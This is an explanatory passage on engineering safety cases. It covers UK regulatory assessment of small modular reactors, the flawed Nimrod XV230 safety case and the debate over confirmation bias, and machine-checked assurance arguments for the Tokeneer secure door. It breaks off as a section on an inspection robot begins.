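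In its *Resolution Plan* (2026), Rolls-Royce SMR promised a new document that would bring together its argument about fuel, with a first issue due in August 2026 and a second in December. Studies of several fuel operations, including the loading of transport casks, were still to come, so the list of hazards was still growing. The company planned to update this list in October and submit the final list of faults in November. Reports on the cranes and fuel-handling machines were due on 17 December, two weeks before the planned end of the entire assessment.

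If some evidence is not ready in time, the company plans to argue that it understands the risk and is managing it properly. An assessor should read that part of the document with particular care, because the company is asking ONR to accept a claim before the evidence exists.

### Whether the final decision has come

By early December 2026 the regulators had not announced a final decision on the Rolls-Royce reactor, and they appear certain to miss the December date. *GDA Step 1 statement summary on the Rolls-Royce SMR* gives the company's first target as August 2026, so the December date was already a delay. The Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (July 2026) says a public consultation on the design will open in February 2027, and the agency has to consider the responses before it decides. The regulators also stop taking public comments about four months before a decision,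 and the Environment Agency's status page, *New nuclear power stations*, was still inviting them in late October.

The regulators do not seem to have published a new end date. In the last two full reviews, which ended in December 2017 and early 2022, the decision came about a year after the consultation opened. The same interval would put the Rolls-Royce decision in early 2028, although the regulators are trying to work faster.

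### What acceptance permits

If ONR accepts a design, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation. The environmental regulators have their own equivalent. ONR's confirmation means it is confident, on the evidence in the generic case, that the plant could be built and operated safely and securely on a site that fits the assumed conditions. If ONR is largely satisfied but significant problems remain, it can issue an interim confirmation, and the company must resolve those problems before safety-related construction can start. It can also decline to issue any confirmation.

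A confirmation has no binding legal status and does not allow anyone to start building. It does not guarantee a site licence, according to Natural Resources Wales' *Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor design completes second step of regulatory assessment*. Before safety-related construction begins, the operator needs that licence, planning permission and environmental permits, and then ONR's separate consent. To get this consent, the operator writes a pre-construction safety report for the actual site, based on the generic case.

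Even a full confirmation comes with a list of issues still to be resolved. ONR records an "assessment finding" when the generic case is good enough but some evidence can only come later, for example from a supplier's detailed design or from tests of the finished plant. The operator has to deal with each finding at the appropriate stage. A design with a confirmation is therefore only partway through the three-phase scheme and well short of an operational safety case.

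### The BWRX-300 and the worth of two steps

The BWRX-300 is a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. Its assessment began in January 2024 and ended after Step 2 in December 2025 because the company had asked for only two steps. The regulators have offered the two-step option since 2019, partly for designs that are not ready for detailed assessment.

The Environment Agency's *World first as GE Vernova completes Step 2 generic design assessment* (2025) reports no fundamental shortfall in environmental protection, but one observation remained open. GE Vernova does not plan to change the design to let operators sort and separate certain radioactive wastes, including used resins that filter the reactor's water. If it cannot show that its approach is the best available, it may have to change the design. The agency also advised the company to think soon about equipment for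 sampling and monitoring discharges, so that there would be space for it.

A two-step result is useful to a government or an investor choosing between designs, because in less than two years specialists have looked for reasons to reject the reactor and found none. The result is much less useful to an operator who wants to build. Someone must still carry out an assessment equivalent to Step 3, including any changes since Step 2, and the operator must resolve the open observations before construction. The operator saves some time because ONR tries not to repeat work it has already judged adequate.

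The Rolls-Royce review shows some of what can turn up after Step 2. That design got the same kind of result in July 2024, with two observations from Step 2. The cyber security observation came 14 months later and was number 14 in the series. None of these later questions necessarily rules out a design, but a company that stopped after Step 2 would not have heard most of them.

### Does early review save money?

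The regulators argue that a designer can change a drawing far more cheaply than a building site, and the space for monitoring equipment is a convincing small example. But they give no figures for the savings, which depend on someone building the reactor. Companies withdrew two of the four designs that entered the first round in 2007. Of the four designs that had received confirmations by 2022, only the EPR, from the French company EDF, is under construction in Britain. Early review of the other three has so far cost money without benefiting a British building project.

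The two-step option therefore looks sensible. A company with no plans to build in Britain, as was the case for the BWRX-300 in December 2025, can check for serious obstacles and put off paying for the detailed assessment. But flaws that only detailed evidence would reveal may surface later, when they cost more to fix.

### Can early acceptance commit the assessor?

An assessor who has accepted a claim at Step 2 may find it awkward to reject it at Step 3, especially after two years of advising the company on how to meet British expectations. ONR recognises part of this danger, and when it decides whether to take on a design, it considers whether the design is mature enough to minimise the risk of ONR "becoming part of the RP's design process" (the RP is the company). That risk is harder to avoid when the reactor is still being designed during its assessment.

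Pressure to approve a design can also come from outside the assessment. World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) lists what happened while Step 3 was open. The government chose the Rolls-Royce design in June 2025 and a site at Wylfa in Wales that November, and the company signed a contract for work on the site's first reactors in April 2026. By November 2026 a contractor had built a prototype of the concrete supports that would help isolate the reactor building from earthquakes. Each of these events makes a refusal more embarrassing or more expensive. The largest sums are still to come, since the final investment decision is not due until 2029. The regulators are also working towards assessments that take only two years, under a government policy of building reactors faster.

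ONR's earlier conclusions remain open to revision. A Step 2 statement is explicitly subject to evidence the company has yet to provide. If the design changes after a confirmation, ONR may reassess the affected parts and any that depend on them. A confirmation lasts ten years, but ONR reconsiders it sooner if important new information appears. To renew it, the company must review the whole case again and may have to improve the design.

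ONR's one commitment is that, when an operator proposes a site, it will not reassess the parts of the case it has already assessed unless something relevant has changed. Few companies would pay for GDA without that promise, but it makes controlling changes very important. The company grades its own design changes by their effect on safety and alerts ONR to the more significant ones. If it wrongly grades a change as minor, the assessors may never look at it. Even a change that everyone notices can leave an outdated argument in the safety case. The developers of an inspection robot have tried to solve this problem by regenerating the argument after each change.

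The record so far does not show whether ONR could refuse a design at the end of its review, because every design that stayed to the end has received a confirmation. The regulators have delayed full acceptance, though. The Environment Agency gave the EPR only interim acceptance in December 2011, and the final decision came a year later. Westinghouse's AP1000, another early design, also received interim acceptance and waited until 2017 for a final decision. Perhaps companies repair or withdraw weak designs before the end, as they are meant to, or perhaps a late refusal is very hard to make. Reviewing a design in phases offers no protection if nobody challenges the safety argument during them, as Britain learned from the safety case for its Nimrod military aircraft.

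One safeguard is to state in advance what acceptance will require. At the end of Step 2, almost a year before the government chose the Rolls-Royce reactor, ONR published two conditions for the reactor's confirmation. The design must be developed far enough to show that it can fulfil the claims, and the safety analysis of that design must be complete. If the evidence falls short, ONR can point to conditions it set before a site or contract was at stake.

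## The Nimrod aircraft and a safety case nobody tested

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod also went through phases, but work on it began only after the aircraft had been flying for about thirty years. The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

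A military board of inquiry investigated the crash, and the government then asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009, three years after the accident. In its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

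### How fuel met a hot duct

The fire started in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment beside a fuel tank. The cross-feed duct, which carried air at around 400 degrees, ran through it. Hawker Siddeley had fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave found that each of these three changes introduced a design flaw that played a crucial part in the accident.

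Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it, though they had photographs and recording equipment from the site. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, which he thought had most likely overflowed during refuelling. He considered a leaking fuel coupling the next most likely source, and a coupling damaged by a failure of the duct itself much less likely. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, as saying that the cause would never finally be determined. That may be true of the fuel's source, but it does little to excuse the safety case, because in all three accounts the fuel reached the same duct in the same bay.

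### Three phases and a handover

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, but work on the Nimrod's had already begun. According to the Nimrod review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the whole job ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which was responsible for keeping the fleet airworthy, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

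When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. For many of these, it had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were unresolved. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

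The project team then had to decide what to do about the outstanding hazards. BAE Systems had left one of them, H73, open and unclassified. H73 was a catastrophic fire involving the cross-feed duct, and the team graded it "Tolerable".

### The argument about hazard H73

Unlike the stalled car at the level crossing, which nobody had thought of, the fatal hazard on the Nimrod was listed in the log. The failure therefore came after the search for hazards, when people had to judge what they had found.

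George Baber, who led the project team, gave evidence about that judgement at the inquest. *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a forum thread, reproduces a news report of what he said. At a meeting in August 2004, the people assessing the hazards had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". Putting this together with the review, the argument seems to have run roughly as follows:

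| Claim | Support | What an assessor could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| The Nimrod is acceptably safe to fly | The team has dealt with every hazard in the log | How many hazards are still open, and why? |
| Hazard H73 is tolerable | An explosion in the dry bay is improbable | How often has fuel leaked, and how often have hot-air ducts failed? |
| An explosion is improbable | The fleet has flown for thirty years | Is it still the same aircraft, doing the same work? |

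A fire in that bay would be catastrophic, so the risk could be tolerable only if a fire was very unlikely. The whole branch therefore depended on the grading of a fire as "improbable". Haddon-Cave called the basis for that grading inadequate, flawed and unrealistic. He also found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long.

Thirty years without such a fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If an event has not happened in *n* hours of flying, and its rate is constant, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. For example, 400,000 hours without a fire (an invented figure) would rule out rates above about one in 133,000 hours. Civil aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a given kind to occur less than about once in a billion hours. The rate was probably not constant either, because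 British Aerospace had added the refuelling equipment partway through those thirty years, the aircraft were wearing out, and the RAF was flying them harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

Better evidence was available in the fleet's records of fuel leaks and duct failures, which could have supported or refuted the grade. Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, Haddon-Cave criticises the fleet's managers for not monitoring trends in leaks or analysing past duct failures. The team could also have reopened H73 in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, four months before the safety case was completed.

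The most useful question would have been how fuel could reach this bay and what would stop the duct from igniting it. The question is deliberately broad because someone who asked only about leaking couplings could have received a reassuring answer and missed the overflow during refuelling. Asking what would happen after ignition would have exposed another gap, because the safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay.

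Baber told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew now. Army Technology reports that he called fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe a "fundamental design flaw". But anyone with a drawing of the bay could have seen before the accident that the couplings and the pipe shared a compartment.

### How the independent check failed

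An assessor who only counted the open hazards would have stopped the handover. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task with too little supervision. It did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully and failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ never clarified its own role. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team could cite QinetiQ as its independent adviser, and QinetiQ could cite BAE Systems' knowledge of the aircraft, but nobody outside BAE Systems had examined the argument.

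The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could not make up for this, because nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, took part in drawing up the case, and very few there knew it existed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, repeats the review's finding that only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to the case.

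The ministry was also under heavy pressure to save money. In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people. The warning was dismissed in the notes of a meeting about the team's report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The organisation that supported the fleet then had to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and the ministry removed a level of supervision above Baber, who said he felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them.

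### Leveson's objection

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, blames the method. She says people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether it is or not. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe concentrate on the evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety.

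Leveson prefers a prescribed process. In the email thread *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) explained that a developer who has to follow specific steps cannot choose what the regulator sees.

The Nimrod accident partly supports her view. "Safe anyway" is a clear example of a conclusion that came before the evidence, and a simple rule against accepting a safety case with open hazards might have done more good than an argument that cost £400,000. But she also says that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, which is not what Haddon-Cave concluded. He blamed particular people and organisations, believed that a proper safety case would have saved the aircraft, and still called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017.

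Confirmation bias also explains only part of what happened. It distorts how people read evidence, and QinetiQ had not read any of the reports. Nor does it explain why BAE Systems kept quiet about the open hazards. The same people would have had to follow a prescribed process. The project team already had a safety management plan, which it did not follow, and QinetiQ's sign-off broke existing regulations. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) attributes part of the failure to organisational malaise. It adds that practice varies so much between industries that it is hard to tell which features of a safety case, or of the culture around it, make a difference.

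Specialists disagree about how serious confirmation bias is in safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that developers only write them at the end of a project, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of it. But a contributor to the email thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* saw no systematic bias in the assessors he knew. He pointed out that some companies present the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require a safety case.

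Experiments could help to settle this. Another message in the *NYTimes* thread suggested testing whether telling reviewers that a system is probably safe makes them worse at finding faults, and whether an explicit argument helps or hinders them. Until someone runs such tests, both sides rely largely on experience and individual accidents.

### Arguing that the system is unsafe

If authors look for evidence that supports their case, one remedy is to have someone look for evidence against it. Squair (2014), also in the *NYTimes* thread, wanted "pitiless" reviews by people with no stake in approval, and said he would trust a safety case more if it argued that the system was unsafe. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby observe that good outside reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly late in the work. They want authors to search for defeaters throughout and record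 what they find. They also describe a countercase, an assurance case for the negation of the top claim.

Someone writing a countercase for the Nimrod might have claimed that a fire in the No. 7 dry bay could destroy the aircraft. Without new research, they could have cited the position of the duct, the temperature of the pipes, the past leaks, the refuelling equipment, the lack of fire suppression and, from November 2004, the rupture on XV227. The project team would then have had to say which part was wrong, and could not have rebutted any of it by citing thirty years of successful flying.

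In one example from Leveson's own work, her team assessed a new American missile defence system for ways it might launch by accident. The team had not been asked to defend the design. By her account, they found so many ways that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every component worked as intended. The assessment was a search for danger, but a developer could also use its results in an argument for safety.

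A failed countercase does not prove that the system is safe, since its author may have lacked imagination or effort. Even a successful one may show only that the safety argument is poor. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) points out that some systems are acceptably safe despite many flaws in the arguments for them. An assessor who finds such a flaw should withhold approval until someone repairs it, without concluding that the system is dangerous. In its guide, the Office for Nuclear Regulation likewise tells inspectors to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe".

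### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft type would have one short case and one risk register. The regulator and the armed services would write the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also recommended a new, independent airworthiness authority.

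He later warned specifically about Goal Structuring Notation. Because its top goal is the claim that the system is safe, the diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He had seen some diagrams that were yards long. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly at the University of York that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where further work is needed.

The change of wording from "safety case" to "risk case" is sensible but modest. Haddon-Cave's proposed definition of a risk case is "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and an author can go looking for confirmation of that too. Bringing the work in-house would not have been enough either, because the ministry's own project team graded hazard H73 as tolerable.

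### What changed in practice

The ministry did create an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which BTW Media credits with stronger oversight and which later underwent an external audit. The new name seems to have had less success, since the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure for defence projects is still titled *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*. The ministry's current safety policy, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), requires regular reviews of risk assessments, more often where the risk is greater. The lessons also reached the nuclear industry, where the inspectors' guide reprints Haddon-Cave's twelve criticisms of military safety cases and tells inspectors to read the relevant chapters of his report.

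The change most closely related to the accident concerns how engineers look for hazards in older aircraft. In a zonal hazard analysis, they examine an aircraft compartment by compartment to identify how the equipment in each one could affect whatever is near it. AAPWG, a British military working group on ageing aircraft, says that an aircraft that has been modified or in service for some time will probably need such an analysis of the whole airframe. XV230 had been modified and had also been in service for some time.

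## A secure entry system whose claims are tied to proofs

QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading any of the reports behind it. A computer can check that a cited document exists and, if the evidence is a mathematical proof, that every step is valid, but it cannot judge reports like Nimrod's. Researchers at the University of York built a tool called Isabelle/SACM to make these checks and tried it on Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room. The argument for Tokeneer is about keeping intruders out, so it is a security assurance case rather than a safety case.

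### A door built as a demonstration

The US National Security Agency (NSA) commissioned Tokeneer to show that developers could reach the upper levels of the Common Criteria at a reasonable cost. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products, with seven levels of assurance. Much of the industry thought the upper levels were too difficult and expensive to reach. Praxis, a British software company, rebuilt part of an existing NSA system. The company specified the system's behaviour in a mathematical notation called Z, refined the specification into a design, and wrote the program in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof.

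Tokeneer reached level 5 in an independent assessment. Praxis Critical Systems' *Security by Construction Engineering Software to Exceed EAL5* (2004) reported no defects in the code and two in the user manual. AdaCore, a company that sells programming tools, lists 9,939 lines of code, 260 days of work and four defects found since delivery in its summary, *Tokeneer*. The NSA released the requirements, designs, code and proofs to the public in 2008, so anyone can try a new method on them.

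To enter, a user puts a card, called a token, into a reader beside the door. The card holds three certificates, which give the user's identity, their clearance and a template of their fingerprint. If the certificates are valid and the fingerprint matches, the station unlocks the door after the user removes the card. The station can also write an authorisation certificate to the card, which lets the user skip the fingerprint check. A guard can unlock the door with an administrator's card.

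Praxis wrote six security requirements for the station. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, proved three of them:

| Requirement | In short | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFR1 | The latch unlocks only for a user with valid credentials or for a guard | Proved |
| SFR2 | It unlocks automatically only at or near the user's permitted hours | Not proved |
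| SFR3 | An alarm sounds whenever the door or latch is insecure | Proved |
| SFR4 | The station never loses audit data without raising an alarm | Left for later |
| SFR5 | Certain audit records always come after certain others | Left for later |
| SFR6 | Settings and the floppy disk change only while an administrator is logged on | Proved |

### From a sentence to a formula

SFR1 is the hardest of the three that Foster and colleagues proved. The first version of the work, Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, covers only ordinary users, which makes the formula short enough to read. With simplified names, it is:

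*Inv* ∧ latch = locked ∧ (*Step* **wp** latch = unlocked) ⇒ (TokenOK ∧ FingerOK) ∨ AuthorisationOK

*Inv* stands for the invariants, conditions that hold in every state the station can reach. *Step* is any one operation of the station, followed by an update of the physical latch. **wp** stands for "weakest precondition", which here describes all the states from which the step can end with the latch unlocked. The formula means that if the latch is locked and the next step can unlock it, the station has either accepted both a card and a fingerprint or found a valid authorisation certificate. The 2020 version adds the guard.

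Translating the English into this formula required two choices. The original sentence applies whenever the latch is unlocked, but the formula covers only the moment of unlocking. The sentence also requires the station to "possess" a token, but the door opens only after the user has removed the card, so in the formula possession means that the station has a record of the last card it read. Both choices seem reasonable, but only someone who understands the door can confirm that they are.

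### The model and the proof

The formal model has 60 variables and 38 main operations. Each operation has a guard, which is a condition that must be true before the operation can run, and a list of changes it makes. The operation that opens the door for a user can run only when the station's status is "waiting for the user to remove a valid token" and the card reader is empty. It then unlocks the latch, sets two timers and returns the station to its idle state.

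To prove SFR1, Foster and colleagues first calculated which states allow the latch to open. For users, these are exactly the states that satisfy the guard condition above, with the right status and an empty reader. That condition doesn't include a fingerprint check, so the proof needs an invariant, as it did for the signal at the level crossing. The invariant states that whenever the station has that status, it has either matched a fingerprint or found an authorisation certificate. Similar invariants cover the human guard. Only the guard's role gives access to the command that overrides the lock, and the role the station has recorded must match the one on the administrator's card.

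The researchers then had to show that none of the station's operations can break an invariant. They did this for 32 operations, with the proof assistant Isabelle automating most of the work.

Praxis's specification did not contain the invariant about fingerprints. Its developers knew that some invariants were missing, but thought that adding them would take a long time and do little for assurance. They had argued for the requirements partly in prose instead. Foster and colleagues found no case in which the door would let the wrong person in, and the missing invariants do not mean that it was insecure. The researchers attribute their own success partly to fifteen years of improvement in automatic proof.

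### The claim that cites the proof

The second half of the tool's name refers to the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, an industry standard that covers both GSN and CAE. Isabelle/SACM adds commands for claims, evidence and the links between them to the documents in which people write Isabelle proofs. The text of a claim can be ordinary English with a link to a theorem in the middle. Nemouchi and colleagues deliberately kept the argument itself outside Isabelle's logic, because otherwise it could not include informal reasoning. (Whether a machine should check the argument as well is a separate dispute.)

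The argument for SFR1 has these parts:

| Part of the argument | Content | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The station satisfies SFR1 | The claim about the formula |
| Claim about the formula | The formula holds in any state that satisfies the invariants | A theorem in Isabelle |
| Context | The station's operations preserve the invariants | Another theorem |
| Context | The formula is a valid version of SFR1 | Nothing; the author marked it "assumed" |

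The document also records that Simon Foster proved the theorem between 2 and 10 April 2019, using the 2019 version of Isabelle.

Foster and colleagues adapted this structure from a pattern by Denney and Pai (2018), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*. The pattern splits a claim that a system meets a requirement into three claims: the model fairly represents the system, the formula captures the requirement, and the model satisfies the formula. Isabelle can settle only the third, and people usually have to review the other two. The written-out argument for SFR1 includes the claim about the formula's meaning as an assumption and has no separate claim that the model matches the real station.

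### What the tool rejects

Isabelle checks the document while the author types, and Foster and colleagues show four mistakes that it catches:

- The author links a claim to nothing, leaving out the end of the link.
- The author links to a claim that does not exist.
- The author links to something of the wrong type, such as a document where there should be a claim.
- The author refers to a link that Isabelle has already rejected.

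The last check also catches a claim that cites an unproved result. If a developer changes the operation that unlocks the door and the old proof of SFR1 no longer works, the theorem will be missing. The evidence that cites it will then produce an error, as will anything that refers to that evidence. A paper safety case would produce no error, and the reference would still look valid.

These checks are useful because a large case can have thousands of references, and people are bad at following all of them. But the checks correspond to only the early part of an assessor's review, when the assessor looks at the form of the argument.

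### What it accepts on human authority

An author can mark any claim as assumed, and Isabelle will accept it. The Nimrod project team could have typed "Hazard H73 is tolerable", marked it "assumed" and seen no error. An assessor would at least have known from the label where to look.

The published argument for SFR1 mistakenly reverses an inference. Each inference in the notation has a source, which gives support, and a target, which receives it. In the 2020 document, the source is the claim that the station satisfies SFR1 and the target is the claim that the formula holds. Taken literally, this means the requirement supports the proof. Isabelle raised no error because both claims exist and have the right type. A reader can easily see what the researchers meant, but a program that relied on the direction of the links would get the argument backwards.

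The dates also do not fit together well. The file said to contain the proof is dated 28 March 2019, five days before work on the proof began. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an old version number that nobody updated. Isabelle stores the dates as plain text, so it does not check whether they are consistent.

SFR2 raises a more serious problem. The requirement allows the station to unlock the door automatically only when the time is close to the user's permitted hours. Praxis had proposed a formula for it, but the formula covers a step in which the station's internal clock cannot move. A condition on the time then holds trivially, much as the crossing with a broken signal was safe because no train could use it. Foster and colleagues noticed this and did not count the requirement as proved. All of the tool's checks would still have passed if they had attached the trivial proof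 to the claim.

The proved formulas do not exactly match the English requirements. The English version of SFR3 calls for an alarm whenever the door is insecure, but the formula requires one only after a timer has run out, which gives people time to walk through. SFR6 refers to an administrator who is logged on, while its formula refers to an administrator's card being in the reader. An assessor would probably accept both differences after asking how long the silent period can last and whether someone can stay logged on after removing the card.

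### From the specification to the real door

Foster and colleagues proved their theorems about a new model, which they translated by hand from Praxis's specification. They followed a fixed method and kept the original names, but did not prove that the model is equivalent to the specification. They also did not cover the later steps from specification to design and from design to SPARK program. To rely on the proof of SFR1 for the working door, an assessor would need evidence for each of these steps. Praxis's own proofs and tests provide some of that evidence.

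In the model, the door's physical latch always copies the station's internal record, so it never jams. None of the six requirements limits how many people may walk through an open door. An authorised user could hold it open for a stranger before the alarm sounds, and all three proofs would remain valid. As with the car stalled on the crossing, somebody has to think of this possibility before a tool can help.

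### Different requirements need different proofs

The proof of SFR1 relies on conditions that are true in every state, but other requirements are about what happens next, or how soon. In *Rigorous Development of Safety-Critical Systems*, Prokhorova (2015) observed that there were few well-defined methods for putting the results of formal verification into safety cases. She worked with Event-B, a modelling language in which the developer starts with a simple model and adds detail in stages, proving that each stage is consistent with the one before. For the crossing, the first model might contain only the train and the barrier, and a later one would add the signal.

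With two colleagues, she developed patterns for building safety arguments from Event-B models, described in *Towards Rigorous Construction of Safety Cases* (Prokhorova, Laibinis and Troubitsyna). The patterns sort safety requirements into classes, with an argument for each class. Three kinds of requirement show why one type of evidence is not enough:

- **A condition that always holds.** No train is on the crossing while the barrier is up. The developer proves this with an invariant, as before, and the evidence is a set of proofs from Rodin, the tool for Event-B.
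- **An event that must follow another.** Every train that approaches eventually crosses. An invariant alone cannot establish this, because it also holds at the crossing whose signal never turns green. A model checker can instead search for a run in which the train waits forever. The developer writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states.
- **A bound on time.** The barrier is down within ten seconds of a train's detection. The model now needs clocks, and the developer needs a checker that can reason about them.

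An assessor can use this to quickly spot a mismatch between a claim and its evidence. For example, if the claim is that an alarm will sound within five seconds, a proof about a model without a clock does not support the time limit.

*Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots* (Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi, 2019) defines three guarantees for use in Isabelle/SACM. If a condition *p* is true now, the first guarantees that *q* will be true in the next state, the second in all later states, and the third, "eventually", in at least one later state. The word "eventually" needs care, because the third guarantee can be proved by showing that some sequence of steps leads to *q*, even if the system never takes that sequence.

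The barrier at the crossing passes this test for "eventually rises" because there is always some sequence of steps that raises it, even though closely spaced trains could keep it down forever. A waiting driver would want a stronger guarantee. Gleirscher and colleagues also leave out some of the timing properties that Prokhorova's patterns cover.

SFR6 requires another kind of proof because it limits who can change something. Foster and colleagues went through the station's operations and showed that none of them can alter the settings or the disk without an administrator's card. Only one operation can change the settings, and its guard requires the card.

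### Turning proofs into arguments

In the Tokeneer case, a whole proof is a single item of evidence. A reviewer who opens it sees instructions to Isabelle, which explain little to anyone who does not use Isabelle. An alternative is to turn the proof itself into an argument an engineer can read.

Basir, Denney and Fischer (2008) took up this problem for automatically generated programs, where it is especially hard to tell which part of the code a proof is about. In *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs*, they converted proofs directly into GSN. The theorem becomes the top goal, each rule of logic used in the proof becomes a strategy, and each premise of the rule becomes a goal below it. For example, a strategy for proving "A and B" has one goal for A and another for B.

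The method works, but the diagrams are full of steps that no reader needs. One example in *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code* (Basir, 2010) is a proof that a program gives a table entry a value before using it. The automatic prover applied 17 rules, and the resulting diagram has 20 goals. Five of them show that 3 is at most 5, which the prover derived from the facts that 5 is greater than 4 and 4 is greater than 3.

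A reviewer who has to approve each of these goals will soon stop reading carefully. Basir therefore removed the prover's internal bookkeeping, merged repeated steps and replaced the arithmetic with one strategy called "partial order reasoning", which left 13 goals. He still chose by hand which steps to keep, and the example is a single small proof about one table entry.

I doubt even a shorter diagram would help much with checking the logic, since a computer does that better. The diagram is mainly useful for showing what the proof assumes.

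Basir and colleagues point out that provers rarely make errors, while errors in the assumptions people write for them are much more common. Standard proof checking does not find those errors. If two assumptions contradict each other, a prover can derive anything from them, including that the program is safe.

For example, the theorem about the table entry, as Basir prints it, has premises that require a variable called pv5 to be both at most 0 and greater than 0, which is impossible. Of these two premises, the diagram lists only the second among those the proof uses, and labels it as an external assumption. A reviewer can therefore see that the proof does not rely on the contradiction, and knows which premise to check against the real program.

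*Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*, a later paper by the same researchers, combines arguments generated from formal analysis with information from other sources. Most reviewers would probably find a short list of assumptions beside each proof more useful than a diagram of the proof's steps.

### The underwater vehicle and ACCESS

The York researchers next applied Isabelle/SACM to the safety controller of an autonomous underwater vehicle. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses this work as its case study and describes a way to organise a whole engineering project around its assurance case. Claims are linked to the requirements, designs, hazard analyses and proofs they depend on.

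The standard format for arguments and the use of Isabelle to check both proofs and references carried over directly from Tokeneer. The main change is that engineers no longer need to work in Isabelle. They draw the argument in a graphical tool, which runs Isabelle in the background when a claim needs a proof. They describe the vehicle's controller in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning, so that formal tools can analyse the diagrams.

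For Tokeneer, the researchers translated the argument from a diagram into Isabelle by hand, whereas the ACCESS tool generates the Isabelle version automatically. This should prevent isolated slips like the reversed link in SFR1, although a mistake in the translator could affect every argument it produces. The tool can also trace a change in a design to the claims it affects, which matters even more for a robot whose design keeps changing.

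Wei and colleagues still require a separate argument that connects the model to the real machine. RoboChart represents the vehicle's hardware as a set of variables and events. If one of those events is "obstacle detected", a proof can show that the controller always responds to it, but the assessor also needs evidence of how often the real sensor detects an obstacle in murky water.

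## An inspection robot whose argument is regenerated after each change

A robot's software may change every few weeks, and each change can leave its safety case out of date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rebuilds part of the argument each time the analysis supporting it runs. The paper's example is an imaginary mission in which a small unmanned vehicle inspects a nuclear store.

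The robot visits four waypoints in a fixed order. At each one it measures the radiation and sends the reading to a monitoring station. It must keep out of known radiation hot spots and end the mission early if its battery runs low.

### Three modes and two thresholds

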